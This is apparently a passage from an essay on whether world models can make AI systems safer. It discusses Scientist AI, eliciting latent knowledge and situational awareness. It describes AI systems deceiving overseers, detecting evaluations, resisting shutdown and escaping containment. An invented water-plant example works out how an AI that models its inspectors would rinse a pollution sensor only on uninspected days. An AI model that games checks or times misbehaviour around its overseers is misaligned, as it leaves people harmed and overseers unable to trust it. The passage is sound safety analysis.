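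Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks just above having no world model, and causal models that experts have fully audited rank two levels higher. By this standard, after researchers find a transition model inside a network, someone still has to turn it into a model that people can check.

The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

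(1 − ε)ⁿ.

When ε is 0.001, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. The reply is correct, but it implies that the guarantee for a long plan may be too weak to use.

Their second reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would itself show that the relevant parts of the world are predictable. This is persuasive for the AI's own plan, but checking a plan is harder than finding one that works, because the checker has to rule out every serious way the plan could cause harm. People might also be unable to build or audit a model as good as the AI's.

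The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. The reply is therefore a good argument against relying on tests alone, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

### Borrowing the model from the agent

Richens and colleagues suggest addressing the shortage of good models by extracting them from capable agents. They expect agents' abilities to outpace people's ability to model complex environments. But their theorem guarantees that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain an accurate transition model, which people could use to check plans. The model would also improve as the agent became more capable and the checks became more important.

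The extracted model has limited promise for safety checks because the theorem's conditions exclude irreversible events such as deaths, which a safety check most needs to predict. The theorem's error bound is also weak for rare transitions. The certificates that Lu and colleagues propose would show where the extracted model is reliable, but only for transitions whose true probabilities someone already knows.

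Another problem is that a checker that relies on knowledge extracted from an agent inherits the agent's errors. Suppose a bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing under a heavy lorry, but the agent's choices imply a chance of 0.1 per cent. A checker that used the agent's figure would approve the lorry's route for the same mistaken reason that the agent proposed it. Extraction could reveal that an agent has proposed a plan its own model predicts will be harmful, but not that the model's prediction is wrong.

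An agent with a wrong goal might also choose badly on purpose, which would make the extracted numbers wrong. It is therefore better to compare an extracted model with measurements and models from other sources than to use it as the only model in a checker.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, would remove goal-directedness instead of checking it from outside. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. People could consult Scientist AI directly or use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's harmful actions.

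The inference machine averages the predictions of different theories, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one gives a proposed action a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it 0.1 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action. A system that relied on a single theory could easily have chosen the second and approved the action.

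Training on human text could teach such a system to imitate people, including their lies and ambitions. The design therefore records most text as "someone wrote X" and treats "X is true" as a separate, unobserved possibility that might explain why they wrote it. A sales brochure is then evidence about what the company wants people to believe, and only indirectly about the product.

For the guardrail to work, the estimates of harm must be accurate, especially for unfamiliar actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy relative to what the data support, not the truth. A predictor whose data ended before anyone had linked asbestos to cancer could honestly estimate that asbestos posed a low risk.

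#### Whether goals could return

One objection is that a powerful predictor might come to pursue goals anyway. Its answers influence people, so it could make its predictions come true. Suppose it publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail, and the bank fails because depositors withdraw their money. If it had predicted that the bank was safe, the bank would have survived. Both predictions would have been accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should give.

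The 2025 proposal addresses this partly by having the system predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction. The developers also train the predictor on fixed data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. It has no memory of earlier queries, so it cannot use that memory to develop a long-term plan. The system also favours short theories. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the evidence is considered, so a theory that includes a hidden agenda starts at a disadvantage.

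These measures remove the direct incentives, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper tries to limit that chance. Its authors prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible predictors by their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

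They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a plan had to pass 20 separate checks, and a predictor wrongly approved it at each one with an independent probability of 0.1, the plan would pass them all with probability 10⁻²⁰. But a trained network's errors often have a common cause. KataGo misjudged one ring of stones after another, and a predictor with a similar blind spot could wrongly approve the plan at all 20 checks without having any goal. The proof allows for this only by assuming that C stays small. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that training never rewards harmful consequences. This makes deliberate deception less likely but does less to rule out blind spots.

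*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the approach would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents do and fall short in both theory and practice. The practical doubt is hard to settle yet because the 2026 paper specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but not an algorithm for it. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million to build such a system, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

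The case also covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds on top of it. The 2025 paper describes how easily a user could create such an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results.

### The diamond and the camera

Both proposals assume that people can find out what a model represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could be difficult even if the model is excellent. The paper's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from theft.

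Developers train one network to predict what the vault's camera will record if the machinery carries out a given plan. A second program searches for plans whose predicted recording still shows the diamond. Some of these plans stop thieves. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes others that let the diamond disappear and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have to represent the screen to predict the image correctly, but it outputs only the image, which appears to show the diamond in place.

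The developers could add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases that people have labelled. But two very different reporters could do well in this training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, while the other works out what a person watching the video would answer.

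Suppose a screen fooled the labellers in 50 of 10,000 training cases. The truthful reporter matches 9,950 labels, while the one that imitates the labellers matches all 10,000, so training favours the imitator. If the developers could find and remove the 50 bad labels, both reporters would match every remaining label. Training would then favour neither, although the two would still disagree the next time a screen fooled people.

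| What happened | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thieves took it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Thieves took it and put up a screen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

A linear probe has the same weakness, because researchers fit it to labels too. The probes on Othello-GPT worked because the rules of the game determine the right label for every square. Gurnee and Tegmark could look up the latitude of a city. Researchers have no such source of labels when the predictor represents something that its human supervisors have missed, and these are the cases in which its knowledge would help most.

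The predictor's concepts may also differ from ours. It might have no pattern for "the diamond is in the vault", only patterns for how light and objects move, and a person would have to work out the answer from those. Researchers had a mild version of this problem with Othello-GPT. The board state was hard to read from inside the model until they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". They found the right labels because they already understood the game. Developers might not know what to look for in a predictor whose model of the vault was better than their own. If thieves replaced half of the diamond with glass, the developers would first have to decide what they meant by "the diamond".

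Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by making the system express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language, each with a probability. Training discourages false explanations by penalising the inconsistent probabilities that arise when an explanation doesn't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the network could still contain knowledge that it can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a predictor may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that this is enough for safety. Whether it is enough depends on how people use the predictor. A guardrail can tolerate missing knowledge if it blocks every action the predictor is unsure about, but not if it blocks only the actions the predictor warns against.

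### When the model includes its overseers

The vault's predictor has no aims, and the harm comes from a search for plans that look good on camera. A single system that had both a wrong goal and a model of the people checking it would be more dangerous. Researchers call a system's knowledge of its own circumstances situational awareness. This includes the fact that it is an AI, how its developers train and test it, and how they are likely to react to what it does.

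Two of the works that Gurnee and Tegmark cite in support of their claim are about this danger. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann start from the fact that rewards are imperfect, so a system sometimes earns a high reward by exploiting a mistake in how people judge its work. People penalise this when they notice it, but a system that can predict what they will notice can exploit only the mistakes they miss, and training will then reinforce that behaviour.

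They then argue that training may give a system broad goals that continue to guide it in new situations. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve many such goals. A system that understands its situation would also have a reason to behave well during training, because misbehaving would lead its developers to change it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good goals.

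*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes how an AI could optimise a flawed measure of what people want, drift towards new goals, seek power and deceive its overseers. Deception requires some model of what the overseers believe and what would change their minds.

The weakest step in these arguments is about goals. More knowledge makes any goal easier to achieve, but that doesn't mean training will produce a broad and harmful one. A system with the right goals could use its situational awareness to warn its overseers about a gap in their tests. The arguments do show that situational awareness makes a bad goal much more dangerous and much harder to detect, which is enough reason to look for both situational awareness and bad goals.

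There is now evidence for some of the ingredients. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper cites studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and work in which systems resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection.

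A model doesn't need a detailed picture of its overseers to recognise a test. Invented company names or unusually tidy files may be enough, just as a ruler was enough for the network that classified skin lesions. Researchers at LawZero have raised the possibility of a signal that doesn't depend on the data, since developers sometimes switch off random activations during training and a network might be able to detect this.

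If a model recognises tests by superficial cues, removing those cues should make it behave in tests more as it does in use. If it reasons about what its developers would want to test, more realistic tests will help less, because it may infer that it is being tested whenever the stakes are high. In both cases, testers should compare its behaviour when it does and doesn't appear to recognise the test, rather than rely on the average.

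### One wrong goal in different systems

An invented example shows how the same wrong goal could lead an AI to act differently depending on what it knows. A town uses an AI to run its water treatment plant. The town wants clean water, but the developers rewarded the AI for low readings on a pollution sensor. Rinsing the sensor keeps its readings low for the rest of the day without cleaning the water. Inspectors visit on 12 announced days a year, take their own samples and compare them with the sensor's readings.

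The first version of the AI is a collection of heuristics. It adds more treatment after rain and rinses the sensor when the reading climbs, whether or not an inspector is present. Sooner or later the reading climbs during an inspection, the AI rinses the sensor, and the sample exposes the mismatch. The AI also makes mistakes that don't serve its goal, such as rinsing a sensor that has broken.

The second version has a map of how polluted each tank is, but no model of what its actions do. Its rules respond to the tanks as well as to the reading, so it rinses the sensor just before dirty water arrives. Its readings look steadier than the first version's, and staff who watched only the readings would think it was the better system. An inspector's sample would still expose it, and a probe might too, if it found that the activations represented high pollution while the sensor showed a low reading.

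The third version has a causal model of the plant and of the inspections. In this model, treatment lowers the pollution and rinsing lowers only the reading. If the inspectors find a mismatch, they shut the AI down, and it can no longer keep the readings low. Suppose that, measured against its goal, a day of proper treatment costs 10, rinsing costs 1 and a shutdown costs 100. If q is the probability of an inspection that day, rinsing has an expected cost of

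1 + 100q.

This is less than 10 when q is below 0.09. On announced inspection days q is 1, so the AI treats the water properly. On the other 353 days q is 0, so the AI rinses the sensor instead, and the town has dirty water even though it passes every inspection.

| What the AI has | How it fails | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Rinses the sensor when the reading climbs, and makes pointless mistakes | Mismatches during some inspections, and odd behaviour in unusual conditions |
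| A map of the pollution | Rinses the sensor before dirty water reaches it | Steady readings, but samples that don't match them |
| A causal model of the plant only | Rinses whenever that is cheaper than treatment | A mismatch at the first inspection of dirty water |
| A causal model of the plant and the inspections | Rinses only when nobody will take a sample | Clean water and correct readings at every announced inspection |

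The third row shows that an AI needs more than a causal model to hide the problem. An AI that modelled the pipes perfectly but didn't represent the inspectors would rinse the sensor even while they were watching. So a safety assessor needs to know which variables a model includes, and above all whether it represents the overseers and the AI itself.

The town could make the inspections unpredictable, but 12 random days a year would give a q of only about 0.03, so the AI would rinse every day until an inspector caught it. With at least 33 random days a year, q rises above 0.09 and treatment becomes the cheaper choice. This works only if the AI can't tell when an inspector is coming. Random inspections also leave the wrong goal in place, so the AI would go back to rinsing if the town cut them.

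With the right goal, the same causal model would make the plant safer. An AI that aimed at clean water would reject rinsing as a response to pollution because its model predicts the water would stay dirty. An AI with the right goal but only heuristics might rinse anyway, because low readings and clean water usually went together in its records.

### Whether values and institutions matter more

Another view is that asking whether a system has a world model is a distraction, and that safety depends mainly on the system's values, how people deploy it and the institutions around it. The water plant example partly supports this view. If outsiders took surprise samples, they would catch the first two versions and deter the third, without anyone looking inside the AI. The simplest solution would have been to reward the AI for clean samples from the start.

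Misuse supports this view more strongly. A predictor with no goals would answer a poisoner as accurately as a doctor, and a better world model would make its answers more useful to both. Three of the four categories in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's overview are about people: malicious use, competition that leads developers to cut corners, and accidents in careless organisations. The fourth is about AIs that pursue their own goals.

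The people who propose world models for safety largely agree that these models are not enough on their own. Dalrymple and colleagues write that technical solutions won't suffice unless the whole world adopts them. Bengio and colleagues call for legislation, regulation and international treaties as well as Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on how people operate it.

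But institutions need to know whether an AI models the people who inspect it. Twelve announced inspections a year would probably be enough for an AI that runs on heuristics, but useless against one that models the inspectors. The town can't tell from a perfect inspection record which kind it has. It also has to check again after each update, because further training can extend a model that covered only the pipes to include the inspectors.
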